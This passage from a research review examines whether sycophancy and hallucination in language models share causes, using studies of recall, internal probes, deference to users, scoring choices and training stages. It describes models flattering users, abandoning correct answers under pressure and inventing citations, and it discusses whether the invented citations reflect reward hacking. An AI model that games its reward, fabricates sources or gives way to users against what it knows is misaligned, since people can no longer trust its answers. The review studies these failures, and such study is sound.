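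GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without written reasoning. Calderon and colleagues left out replies that declined to answer, so a failure of recall usually means wrong answers. A model must get all four questions right, which makes it fairly easy to fail, and the article may help it guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. When the reasoning models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't stored. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest.

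For facts of this kind, the gap view describes small models better than large ones. Its supporters could widen "gap" to include facts that a model stores but can't retrieve at the moment. But then the gap would no longer distinguish hallucination from sycophancy, because experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that a model agreeing with a mistaken user may never retrieve the right answer either.

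### A strong association instead of a user

A model can also retrieve each fact correctly but fail to combine them. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 descriptions, each fitting two similar scientists except for one decisive fact, and asked models which scientist was meant. Their example is a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". This rules out Albert Einstein and leaves Enrico Fermi, but a model may choose Einstein because he is strongly associated with relativity.

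Error rates ranged from 2.5% for one setting of Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Hu and colleagues also asked the models about the decisive fact for each scientist separately. Depending on the model and its reasoning setting, 36% to 80% of the errors came on questions where the model had given both facts correctly. The shares were highest for Gemini, which made few errors and had helped to write the questions, but the share was above half for most of the other settings too. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, no model got more than 3.4% wrong.

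These errors are not sycophancy, because no user had suggested an answer. Yet they look much like the overrides that, on the rival view, occur only in sycophancy, with a strong association instead of a user's opinion overriding what the model knows. Hu and colleagues did not observe the association inside the models, and fame alone doesn't explain the errors, which were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. If they are right about the cause, models can fail to use relevant knowledge even when they are not deferring to a user.

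### Knowledge that shows up only inside the model

Some researchers measure a model's knowledge from its activations instead of its answers. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that a probe could pick out the right answer in cases where the model gave a wrong one. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that on 9% of questions, a score computed from the model's internal state ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate, although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

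A probe can make knowledge look more deeply hidden than it is. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a very small model, Qwen3 0.6B, 1,200 arguments, half of them valid, and asked whether each conclusion followed from the premises. The model answered "yes" every time, while a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid arguments with an AUROC of 0.96. But the difference between the model's own raw scores for "yes" and "no" already contained most of this information, separating the arguments with an AUROC of 0.89. The scores were shifted so far towards "yes" that "no" never scored higher. Subtracting one constant to correct this shift raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect.

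This model had a general bias towards answering "yes", which looks like extreme flattery, although no user had endorsed any of the conclusions. Such a bias would inflate measured sycophancy in any test where the user states an answer and asks "Am I correct?", as in Pandey's, because the model would agree with mistaken users without deferring to them. Asking whether the same statement is true, without attributing it to a user, would reveal the bias. The bias also fits none of the three views very well. A readiness to assent is consistent with the over-compliance view, but a constant was enough to correct most of it.

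On TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that output signals such as the model's confidence detected errors with an AUROC of only 0.44 to 0.64, while probes of its internal activations reached 0.80 to 0.94. A model that confidently repeats a misconception gives no outward sign of error. However, the probes were trained on labelled pairs of true and false answers, so they may partly have learned what misconceptions sound like. Models can also be confident in errors that are not misconceptions. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) examines models that answer wrongly despite knowing the correct answer, and in one of its settings about 20% of Mistral's hallucinations passed the study's threshold for certainty.

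*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) proposes that a model's internal signals of truth arise in two ways, one that depends on information flowing from the question and another that draws on the generated answer. This would support the view that hallucination is more than one failure, since a model could lose one signal and keep the other.

### When it is reasonable to defer

Sycophancy raises the opposite problem, because a model that moves towards a user's claim may have had little knowledge to override. In that case moving can be the right thing to do. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and users who volunteer an answer to such questions are right 70% of the time. Bayes' rule says how far the claim should move the model:

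odds after the claim = odds before × (0.7 ÷ 0.3)

The user's statement should make a model switch answers if the model had given the user's answer a 40% chance, which rises to 61%, but not if it had given it a 1% chance, which rises only to 2.3%. If users are no better than chance on the question, the multiplier is 1 and neither probability should change.

A bare opinion is therefore weak evidence, and sycophancy is giving it more weight than it deserves. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* adds that a change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct. A model has not been sycophantic if it followed good evidence to a wrong answer. Adopting an unsupported claim is too deferential even when the claim is true.

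Models give in to users more when they are unsure. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 240 short moral scenarios to eleven recent commercial models and measured uncertainty by asking each model for its verdict 21 times. They then replayed a conversation in which the model gave its verdict and the user said, fairly confidently, that the opposite was true. They also replayed the conversation without the user's reply, to account for verdicts that would have changed anyway.

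Across ten of the models, the user's opinion changed verdicts about 40 percentage points more often when the model's own verdicts had been divided than when all 21 had agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the opinion raised the rate of change by 92 points on the ten scenarios where the model was least sure, and by 17.5 points on those where its verdicts had been unanimous. Unanimous scenarios were so numerous that they accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models most affected by opinions. So deference increases with doubt but doesn't require it. However, moral scenarios have no agreed right answer, and a model that gives 21 matching verdicts could still have up to a 13% chance of giving a different one.

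Huang and Zhang also found changes of verdict that look like deference but mostly aren't. When the conversation contained a verdict that the model seldom gave, pushback moved nine of the ten models back to their usual verdict, and what the user said made little difference. In factual tests, if a model's first answer is unrepresentative, researchers could likewise mistake a return to its usual answer for deference.

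The kind of pushback also mattered. How easily a model was swayed by stated opinions was almost unrelated to how easily it was swayed by challenges that offered no alternative (the rank correlation was −0.01). Opinions swayed GPT-5 mini the most, raising the rate at which it changed its answers by 38 points, but a mild challenge raised it by only 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the figures were 13 and 22. This difference in behaviour is some of the best behavioural evidence that sycophancy is more than one thing, and it fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the two situations involve partly different attention heads. On arithmetic, one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without doing any written work.

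Models might still be adopting users' wrong answers out of a trained habit of pleasing people, with doubt merely making this easier. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tests this on multiple-choice questions that four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic had answered correctly. The models adopted a wrong answer more often when a seemingly credible source endorsed it than when the user did. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, the models tended to side with the source. They also followed a source more often when its stated record of accuracy was higher. But an unsupported claim swayed them more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

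The same study compared replies that the user would see with replies that only an independent grader would see. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. This is evidence against the idea that the models were seeking approval in the conversation, but weaker evidence against over-compliance in general. Both prompts included a statement that only factual correctness would affect the model's score, which may have weakened any tendency to please the user. A habit learned in training could also persist when the user won't see the reply.

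Neither of the first two views fully explains these results. A model that defers to the user when it is unsure overrides little or no knowledge of its own, and if the user's claim is the best information available, adopting it fills a gap in the model's knowledge. The models also deferred to sources whose approval they had no reason to seek. Giving too much weight to claims in the prompt would explain both kinds of deference, but not why a model invents a capital for Velmora when the prompt doesn't suggest one.

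### False premises

A question with a false premise can produce both failures in a single reply. The FalseQA test, which Gao and colleagues used, includes a question about a cat's feathers. A model that answers it leaves the false premise uncorrected, which resembles sycophancy, and then makes something up about the feathers, which is hallucination.

Whether the first step is sycophancy depends on what the model knows and what the user believes. A model can easily tell that cats have no feathers, but it can't check a claim about an obscure person in the same way, so accepting that claim may only reflect ignorance. The user may also not believe the premise. Kim and colleagues took the term "semantic illusion" from a finding in psychology. When researchers ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Most of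 them fail to check a detail that the question takes for granted, rather than trying to please the researcher, and a model might make the same mistake.

The over-compliance view predicts that a model that readily accepts false premises will also defer to stated opinions and invent answers to neutral questions. On the rival view, accepting a false premise should resemble agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion when the model has the information to reject the premise, and should resemble its response to the Velmora question when it doesn't. If sycophancy and hallucination each cover several different failures, overlooking a false premise could be a third kind of error with its own causes.

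In the *SPINE* conversations, the commercial models corrected most false premises in their first replies. But those results don't separate premises that a model knew to be false from ones it didn't. Three wordings of the same claim would do that and would also separate deference from oversight:

| Wording | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|
| Do cats have feathers? | The model doesn't know |
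| I think cats have feathers. Do they? | It defers to a stated belief |
| Why do cats shed their feathers in spring? | It doesn't check what the question assumes |

A model that failed only on the last would have the knowledge and resist the user's opinion, but still accept the premise.

The nearest large experiment, reported in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026), tested 14 open models on about 42,000 factual questions, with 21 ways of expressing a right or wrong opinion. All 21 assert or report the claim and then ask for the answer, so the results don't show what happens when the claim itself is a question or a hidden premise. Firmness mattered, and "I am not very sure that the answer is X" was the least persuasive wording whether X was right or wrong. Claims of expertise, social pressure and authority over the model made little difference,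 with accuracy varying by at most 2 percentage points within each group of wordings.

"We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" lowered accuracy the most, by 29 percentage points to 28% when X was wrong. The next strongest wording, which credited the claim to an expert, lowered it by 16. Seo and colleagues attribute the 29-point drop to presenting the opinion as shared. But the wording also changes the question. Someone who says what "we" think and then asks what "we" think has already supplied the answer, so repeating it is reasonable. The 21 wordings also included "We think the answer is X. What do you think the answer is?", which must have lowered accuracy by no more than 16 points, since that was the second-largest drop. At least 13 of the 29 points therefore depend on the changed question.

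### After the model has agreed

An error that begins as deference can turn into something like hallucination later in the same conversation. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, started with facts that a model got right in two different wordings. A user then insisted on a wrong answer for up to four turns. Once the model had adopted that answer, they asked the question again, either in the same conversation or in a new one. The table gives percentages, and its last two columns cover only cases where the model had given way.

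| Model | Adopted the wrong answer | Right when asked again | Right in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 83 | 93 | 98 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 55 | 90 | 95 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96 | 8 | 89 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 7B | 93 | 100 | 87 |

Llama and the DeepSeek model agreed with the error about equally often, but only Llama seemed unable to correct it afterward. A switch rate would not show this difference. The high figures in the last column also show that agreeing had not damaged the models' knowledge, as expected, since a conversation doesn't change a model's weights.

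The two ways of asking again used different wording, so Dutta and colleagues ran a closer comparison on 46 of Llama's failures. Llama gave the right answer 16 times with the whole conversation in place, and 42 times with only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement before the final question. In an earlier run that removed the user's pressure but kept Llama's original, correct answer, Llama was right only 23 times. Much of the loss in accuracy seems to come from being asked again after answering, perhaps because a repeated question suggests that the first answer was wrong.

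A model that fails to recover isn't always repeating the user's claim, either. Dutta and colleagues looked at 126 replies from five models, each given with the whole conversation in context. The model was right in 68, hedged or abstained in 36, and repeated the user's claim in only 20. The user wasn't pressing the point in those turns, so someone who read just one of the 20 replies could easily mistake it for an ordinary hallucination.

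### Following a false document

The last kind of error depends on what researchers count as an error. In FaithEval's counterfactual items, a passage contradicts the model's training. Siu and colleagues count departing from the passage as hallucination, while Gao and colleagues count following it as over-compliance.

To see how this affects the comparison with sycophancy, suppose an intervention makes a model rely less on whatever its prompt contains. Researchers test the intervention on 100 questions in which the user is mistaken and on 100 counterfactual passages.

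| What they count | Before | After | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to the user's wrong answer | 40 | 25 | Less sycophancy |
| Answers that follow the passage | 80 | 60 | Less over-compliance |
| Answers that depart from the passage | 20 | 40 | More hallucination |

The last two rows describe the same replies. A researcher using the second row would conclude that sycophancy and over-compliance decrease together and probably share a mechanism, while one using the third would conclude that reducing sycophancy makes hallucination worse. The model has changed in only one way, and the conclusions differ entirely because of the scoring.

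This affects the evidence from *H-Neurons*, where amplifying the neurons generally made models follow FaithEval's false passages more often. Under Siu and colleagues' scoring, amplifying neurons selected for predicting hallucination therefore made the models hallucinate less. The results on false premises, pushback and harmful requests don't depend on the choice of scoring, but the FaithEval result can support a link between compliance and hallucination only if following the passage counts as an error.

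Averaging can hide the problem. Siu and colleagues combine the counterfactual items with items whose passage contradicts itself, which the model should point out, and items whose passage lacks the answer, where the model should abstain. An intervention that makes a model less compliant might lower its score by 20 points on the counterfactual items and raise it by 20 points on the unanswerable ones. If nothing else changed, the average would stay the same, and the intervention would appear to have no effect on hallucination.

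The right scoring depends on what the user wants. Someone who asks what a contract says needs the contract's answer even if the contract is mistaken, while someone who asks where Marie Curie was born probably wants the truth. A good reply could report what the passage says and add that it is false, but a multiple-choice test doesn't allow that. Researchers could instead ask what each passage says and, as a separate question, what is true. A model that gave the passage's answer to both questions would be relying too much on its prompt, while one that gave its own answer to both would have the different fault of ignoring the document.

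## Where each comes from in training, and whether they change together

Experiments on models at successive stages of training don't fit the common account, in which hallucination and sycophancy have neatly separate origins. In that account, hallucination begins in pretraining, when a model learns to predict a vast body of text that leaves out many facts, and sycophancy begins in preference training, because the people who judge replies tend to like agreement. Each half has a precise theory behind it. If the account is right, no single feature of training causes both failures, and one could decline while the other grows.

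### Errors from learning to predict text

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a base model will state falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting new text. A model that always replied "I don't know", or that only repeated sentences from its training text, would never state a falsehood, but it would be bad at predicting new text.

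Their argument starts from an easier task than writing, namely sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can double as a sorter, because one can count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors, and prove that, roughly,

share of the model's own statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of test statements it sorts wrongly.

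A stranger's name, for example, doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model can only guess at random whether a birthday it has never seen is correct. It guesses wrong half the time, which brings the right-hand side to nearly 100%, so almost every such date the model supplies will be false.

To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues count the facts that appear only once in the training text. Suppose the text states people's birthdays a billion times, and 20% of those statements concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else. The model may well have memorised these dates. They matter because of a statistical result that goes back to Alan Turing: the share of things seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. About 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will therefore concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen.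 If text about people usually gives a date instead of admitting that nobody knows it, a model that imitates the text will give a date too. The full bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of statements whose fact appears only once, N is the number of statements, 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. (A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% sure.) In the example, the two middle terms are each about half a percentage point, so the model gets at least 19% of the questions wrong, less δ. With only a thousand statements, the third term would exceed 1 and the bound would say nothing. An earlier version of the bound has a different weak spot. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, it becomes empty when the training text is very large compared with the number of statements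 it leaves out, unless one adds a further assumption.

The bound depends on δ being small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes δ small, because a badly calibrated model could predict its training text better just by rescaling its probabilities. But this argument applies only to base models. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions, did sums on a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but would be badly calibrated in this sense. So the proof doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable in a finished assistant.

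Rare facts are not the only source of error in pretraining. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". A related model, R1, spelled out the word in its written reasoning and correctly counted one. Models read text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters hard unless they spell the word out, so V3's error didn't come from a missing fact about the word. Models also repeat misconceptions that are common in their training text. Under the theory, hallucination therefore has several origins, and only rare facts involve the kind of knowledge gap that the Velmora question exposes. The argument about birthdays also doesn't cover the facts that Calderon and colleagues found large models store but fail to recall.

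### Grading that rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers can teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. In nine of the ten popular tests they examined, a right answer earns credit, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know".

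They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t sure, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for a guess becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table compares this with the 0 points that the model gets for abstaining.

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | 1 point off if wrong (t = 50%) | 3 points off if wrong (t = 75%) |
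|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 |
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

(Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2 points, but their formula makes it 3.)

Suppose a model can correctly answer 70 of 100 test questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others. Without a penalty for errors, it scores 77.5 on average if it guesses and 70 if it abstains, so guessing raises its score while adding 22 or 23 false statements. If each error loses 3 points, guessing lowers its average score to 10.

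This shows that guessing is the best strategy for such tests, but not that the tests cause models to guess. Kalai and colleagues' theory about incentives is plausible because developers compare models by their test scores, but they didn't change the grading during training and count the resulting hallucinations.

There is also evidence that post-training (everything that follows pretraining) can make one kind of hallucination, fabricated citations, far more common. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested open models at successive stages of training on 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. Fabrication of citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Some of these rates are probably too high, because the automatic judge, which searched the web, sometimes failed to find works that exist.

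Naboulsi also kept each model fixed and changed only the prompt. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models but reduced it in the three original base models. The two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. A fourth base model, added later, fabricated more when asked for citations, and the difference narrowed to 41.5 points. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect than asking for citations, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

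"Reward hacking" in the title means scoring well on a stand-in for the real goal while doing worse on the goal itself. For example, a judge who counts sources without looking them up would reward invented ones. Naboulsi expected that if this had taught the models to fabricate, fabrication would increase most on the questions that most encouraged it, but it didn't. Instruction-following would also explain the results, since a model trained to do as it is told will supply citations whether or not it has real ones. This explanation is close to the over-compliance view. Later training leads the model to invent a citation when pretraining has left it without a real one.

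### How preference training can amplify agreement

Preference training often has two steps. Developers first use people's choices between replies to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score. They then adjust the language model to produce replies with higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Shapira and colleagues start from the ideal solution to this second step:

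new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward),

where β is how hard the training pushes for reward. It follows that, for a given false claim, the model will agree more often exactly when

average of e^(β × reward) over agreeing replies > average of e^(β × reward) over correcting replies.

When β is small, this comes down to whether agreeing replies get a higher reward on average.

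If a model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and training gives every agreeing reply a reward of 1 and every correcting reply a reward of 0, the model will agree 54% of the time after training with β = 1 and 76% with β = 2. With the same rewards and β = 1, a model that knows the subject well and agrees only 1% of the time will rise to just 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues show that the change scales with the share of agreeing replies multiplied by the share of correcting ones, so it is smallest when the model nearly always gives the same kind of reply. This fits Huang and Zhang's finding that models defer most when unsure.

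When training pushes hard, agreement can increase even if corrections have a higher average reward, so checking only the averages can mislead a developer. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while 90% of agreeing replies get 0 and 10% get 5, for an average of 0.5. With β = 0.1, the condition favours corrections (1.11 against 1.06), and agreement declines. With β = 1, it favours agreement (15.7 against 2.7), because the rare replies with very high rewards count for much more.

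The same happens if the model isn't retrained but instead writes several replies to each message and sends the one with the highest reward. The more replies it writes, the more the outcome depends on which kind of reply is most common among those with the very highest rewards.

The theory assumes the model reaches the ideal solution, which real training only approximates. But in Shapira and colleagues' experiments, reward gaps were common, and behaviour drifted in every set-up they tried. They trace the gap to the people who judge the replies. If these people tend to prefer replies that affirm their stance, the reward model learns to score such replies higher.

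Their theorem applies to any behaviour, so it covers guessing as well as agreement. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess scores higher on average than "I don't know", so weak training will increase guessing. If the model can't tell its good guesses from its bad ones, it will hallucinate more. The two theories are therefore similar, but they don't give sycophancy and hallucination a common cause, because the rewards for agreeing and for guessing can change separately. For example, developers could recruit judges who penalise agreement with false claims, but still give every "I don't know" a score of zero.

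### Sycophancy before preference training

The theory describes how existing sycophancy is amplified, so it doesn't explain where sycophancy starts. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) looked for its origin in 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These included base models, versions from after supervised fine-tuning (in which a model imitates example replies) and after preference training, and the released assistants.

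They separated two things that a switch rate mixes together. The lead is how far the model prefers its own answer to the suggested one, and the push is how much of that lead the suggestion takes away:

lead = log(probability of own answer) − log(probability of suggested answer)

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose one model gives Canberra 50% and Sydney 20%, a lead of 0.92, and another gives them 95% and 1%, a lead of 4.55. If a user's claim that the answer is Sydney pushes both models by the same amount, 2, the first switches to Sydney, while the second still gives Canberra about 13 times the probability of Sydney.

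Post-training increased the typical lead by a factor of two to twenty, depending on the model and the questions, while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four question sets. When the claim came before the question, the post-trained models switched less often than their base models because their leads were larger, not because the claim influenced them less. A low switch rate can therefore reflect confidence in an answer rather than resistance to the user's claim. Larger leads also make a model less likely to give up a wrong answer when the user is right.

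Yao and colleagues found that every base model they tested already gave some sources more weight than others. They made ten comparisons, such as whether a professor swayed a model more than a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The direction of these comparisons matched between base models and their released descendants in 196 of 200 cases. This kind of deference can't originate in preference training, because base models haven't had any.

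Much of what looks like deference in a base model may just be a tendency to repeat a letter that appeared recently. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse any answer, yet it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B.

Yao and colleagues got different results when the user objected after the model had answered. They sorted the questions each model knew into five groups by the size of the lead. When the user said, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models gave up no more than a fifth of their right answers in almost every group, and almost none where the lead was largest. The released assistants gave up more than half of the answers with the smallest leads, and between 6% and 52% of those with the largest.

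If the user instead named a wrong answer at this point, post-trained models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they could answer correctly, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. Every post-trained version of OLMo 2 gave up even its firmest answers every time. Qwen 2.5's assistant gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers, a smaller share than its base model, so post-training doesn't inevitably cause this weakness.

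Yao and colleagues conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining and that giving way in conversation comes from post-training. The second conclusion is less secure. It rests on three base models, because the fourth stopped answering with a letter after the user's reply. One of the three, Llama 3.1 8B, about half the time switched to a wrong answer the user named, however large a lead its original answer had. Yao and colleagues also cite Genadi and colleagues, who saw smaller base models abandon about half their answers after a bare challenge.

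The amplification theory does not easily explain when in training models start giving way. In Tülu 3, which starts from the same base model as Llama 3.1, the version trained only to imitate example replies was the most likely to give way after a bare challenge, and preference training then made it less likely to do so. OLMo 2 became more likely to give way at every stage. Shapira and colleagues' condition allows for both outcomes, since the direction depends on the reward, but the behaviour did not begin with preference training in either family. It may have come from example conversations in which assistants apologised and changed their answers, but Yao and colleagues could not tell which ingredient of the training was responsible.

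Signs of sycophancy also appear inside models very early in pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for a sycophancy direction in versions of OLMo 3 7B saved throughout its pretraining. They had each version continue descriptions of a character who agrees with people regardless of the facts, and of a character who doesn't. They found a usable direction after the model had read 0.22% of its training text. Adding that early direction to the finished assistant's activations still made its replies more sycophantic.

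The direction shows that the model could portray a flatterer, not that it was inclined to flatter. That ability is unsurprising, since the model's training text is full of flatterers. The same method found a direction for an evil character equally early in training, and few would conclude from this that the finished assistant is evil. Like the base-model results in *H-Neurons*, the finding is evidence that what makes a failure possible exists before a model becomes an assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that adding the sycophancy direction had less effect after preference training than before it, which is another case in which preference training seems to have reduced sycophancy.

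Pretraining and later training both affect sycophancy and hallucination, so the common account is wrong to assign each failure to a different stage. Pretraining leaves gaps in a model's knowledge and also teaches it to give weight to claims in its prompt. Later training can make a model invent more citations and give in to objections more often, though it can also make it give in less often. There is no obvious single cause of both failures at either stage.

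### What newer models have stopped doing

If one tendency lies behind both failures, they should decline together as models improve. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each finding and called it "expired" if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by the end of the period. By then 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger. Several of them concern the two failures:

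| | Expired | Weakened | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Fabricating citations | Errors in niche subjects; inventing names of software packages | |
| Sycophancy | Abandoning right answers when challenged | | Praise that follows the user's preference |

A finding can count as expired even if the effect persists at a lower rate or remains strong in individual models. In 2023, 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's short literature reviews were fake, so by this standard the finding has expired if the rate is now 11% or lower. The newest commercial models are well below that threshold, as Turner (2026), discussing the study under the same title, puts the current frontier at or near zero for fabricated citations. Naboulsi's figure is much higher, at 56.7%, but Naboulsi tested open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters and asked different questions.

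One plausible reason each family splits is that some errors are easy to check. A developer can look up a citation or compare an answer with the right one, then penalise the model for getting it wrong. Praise can't be checked this way, because nobody can look up how good a poem is, and users may well reward flattery. Errors in niche subjects can be checked in principle, but each concerns a fact that rarely or never appeared in the training data, so correcting one does nothing to fix the next, as the birthday argument would predict. Invented package names are an exception, since they have only become less common even though a search of a public registry would expose them.

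The rise in flattering praise is evidence against a single general tendency to please, because all forms of such a tendency should have weakened together. It is little evidence about factual sycophancy, since praise and agreement looked so separate in Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiments. The best-known forms of factual sycophancy and hallucination did fade over the same two years, but this doesn't show that they are the same failure, because clearly different errors, such as miscounting letters and getting sums wrong in unusual number bases, faded too.

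A study by UNESCO and University College London seems to contradict the finding that models no longer abandon right answers. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged 15 models' correct answers to climate questions, first with simple disagreement and then with claims of expertise and fabricated evidence. Every model gave way, and some endorsed false claims, such as that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change. About eight in ten of the changes came at the first sign of disagreement.

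The eight-in-ten figure is the share of changes that came at the first disagreement, not the share of right answers that changed. Suppose two models each give 1,000 right answers, and one changes 50 of them while the other changes 800. If 40 of the first model's changes and 640 of the second's come at the first disagreement, the figure is eight in ten for both. Likewise, "every model gave way" could mean that each gave up one answer or hundreds. So the two studies may not conflict, since models might seldom give up a right answer, as Queen and Zou's verdict suggests, even if none is completely immune. In the *SPINE* conversations, too, even the most resistant model collapsed on many questions when a user argued for long enough.

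Most of the changes came before the user had offered any evidence, real or fabricated, so most were sycophantic.

Kitson (2026), in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, reports that the models were 90% accurate on neutral questions, so many of the changed answers probably went against information the models had learned. According to Global Issues, accuracy varied with language, from 88.6% in English to 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. The training data may have contained less about climate in Swahili, making the relevant facts rarer, or the models may have processed the Swahili questions less well. One test of how the two failures are linked would be to compare how often models change their answers when challenged in each language, using only questions they get right in both. If a model is easier to sway when the correct answer has a smaller lead over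 the alternatives, it should change its answers more often in Swahili than in English.

### What a correlation would show

A more direct approach is to measure both failures in many models and see whether the models that hallucinate more are also more sycophantic. But as the letter-counting example shows, a correlation could mislead, because any two weaknesses that shrink as models improve will be correlated even if they have nothing else in common.

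Researchers can partly correct for this if they also have a measure of general ability. Call sycophancy S, hallucination H and ability A, and write r(SH) for the correlation between the first two. The correlation that remains once ability is held constant is

(r(SH) − r(SA) × r(HA)) ÷ √((1 − r(SA)²) × (1 − r(HA)²)).

Suppose sycophancy and hallucination each have a correlation of −0.8 with ability, and 0.64 with each other. Their shared link to ability would fully account for the 0.64, because −0.8 × −0.8 = 0.64, so the partial correlation controlling for ability would be 0. If the two failures had a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the partial correlation would be 0.44, but with 20 models its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 0.75. Models from the same developer share data and methods, so 20 models provide less evidence than 20 independent cases would.

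Holding ability constant can also remove a real connection between hallucination and sycophancy. A model that has learned more facts has fewer gaps to fill, so it hallucinates less. It probably also gives correct answers a larger probability lead over wrong ones, so it yields less to pressure from users. But this connection would come from knowledge rather than a tendency to please, so it wouldn't support the over-compliance view.

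Confidence could also produce the opposite pattern. A model that is very sure of everything will resist a mistaken user, but it will also state its own errors firmly instead of abstaining. Among equally able models, those with the lowest switch rates might then hallucinate the most. Yao and colleagues found that post-training increased the models' leads much more than their accuracy, which makes this a serious possibility.

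The comparison also depends on what each rate includes. Anthropic, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog, reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic's classifier checked whether Claude held its position when challenged, gave deserved praise and spoke frankly. A developer's overall rate could therefore change because users brought different topics or the model flattered them less, even if it handled false factual claims the same way. Correlating such a rate with scores on trivia questions would provide little evidence about how the two failures are related.

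Successive versions of one model are better to compare than different models, because they share the same pretraining and often have similar accuracy. Naboulsi did half of this work and Yao and colleagues did the other half, in separate sets of models. After post-training, models fabricated citations more often, switched less often to a claim stated before the question, and generally gave in more often to an objection. In those results, hallucination rose along with one form of sycophancy while another form fell. To confirm the pattern, researchers would need to measure all three behaviors in the same models at every stage of training, with neutral questions to track what each version knows. OLMo and Tülu are good candidates because their developers release the intermediate versions.

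## What reducing one does to the other

Comparing models or stages of training can show whether sycophancy and hallucination rise and fall together, but not whether changing one changes the other. Researchers can test that by reducing one and measuring the other. If one tendency causes both failures, a remedy for either should reduce both. If the failures are separate, a remedy for one should not affect the other. If each term covers several different failures, the result should depend on which kind of sycophancy or hallucination the researchers measure. Reducing one failure can also make the other worse, which none of these three views predicts.

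### Accuracy and hallucination

Researchers who reduce sycophancy often check for side effects by measuring accuracy on neutral questions. Accuracy doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions, so it doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates. Suppose two models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. One gets 200 wrong and abstains on 100, while the other gets 50 wrong and abstains on 250. Both are 70% accurate, but the first hallucinates four times as often.

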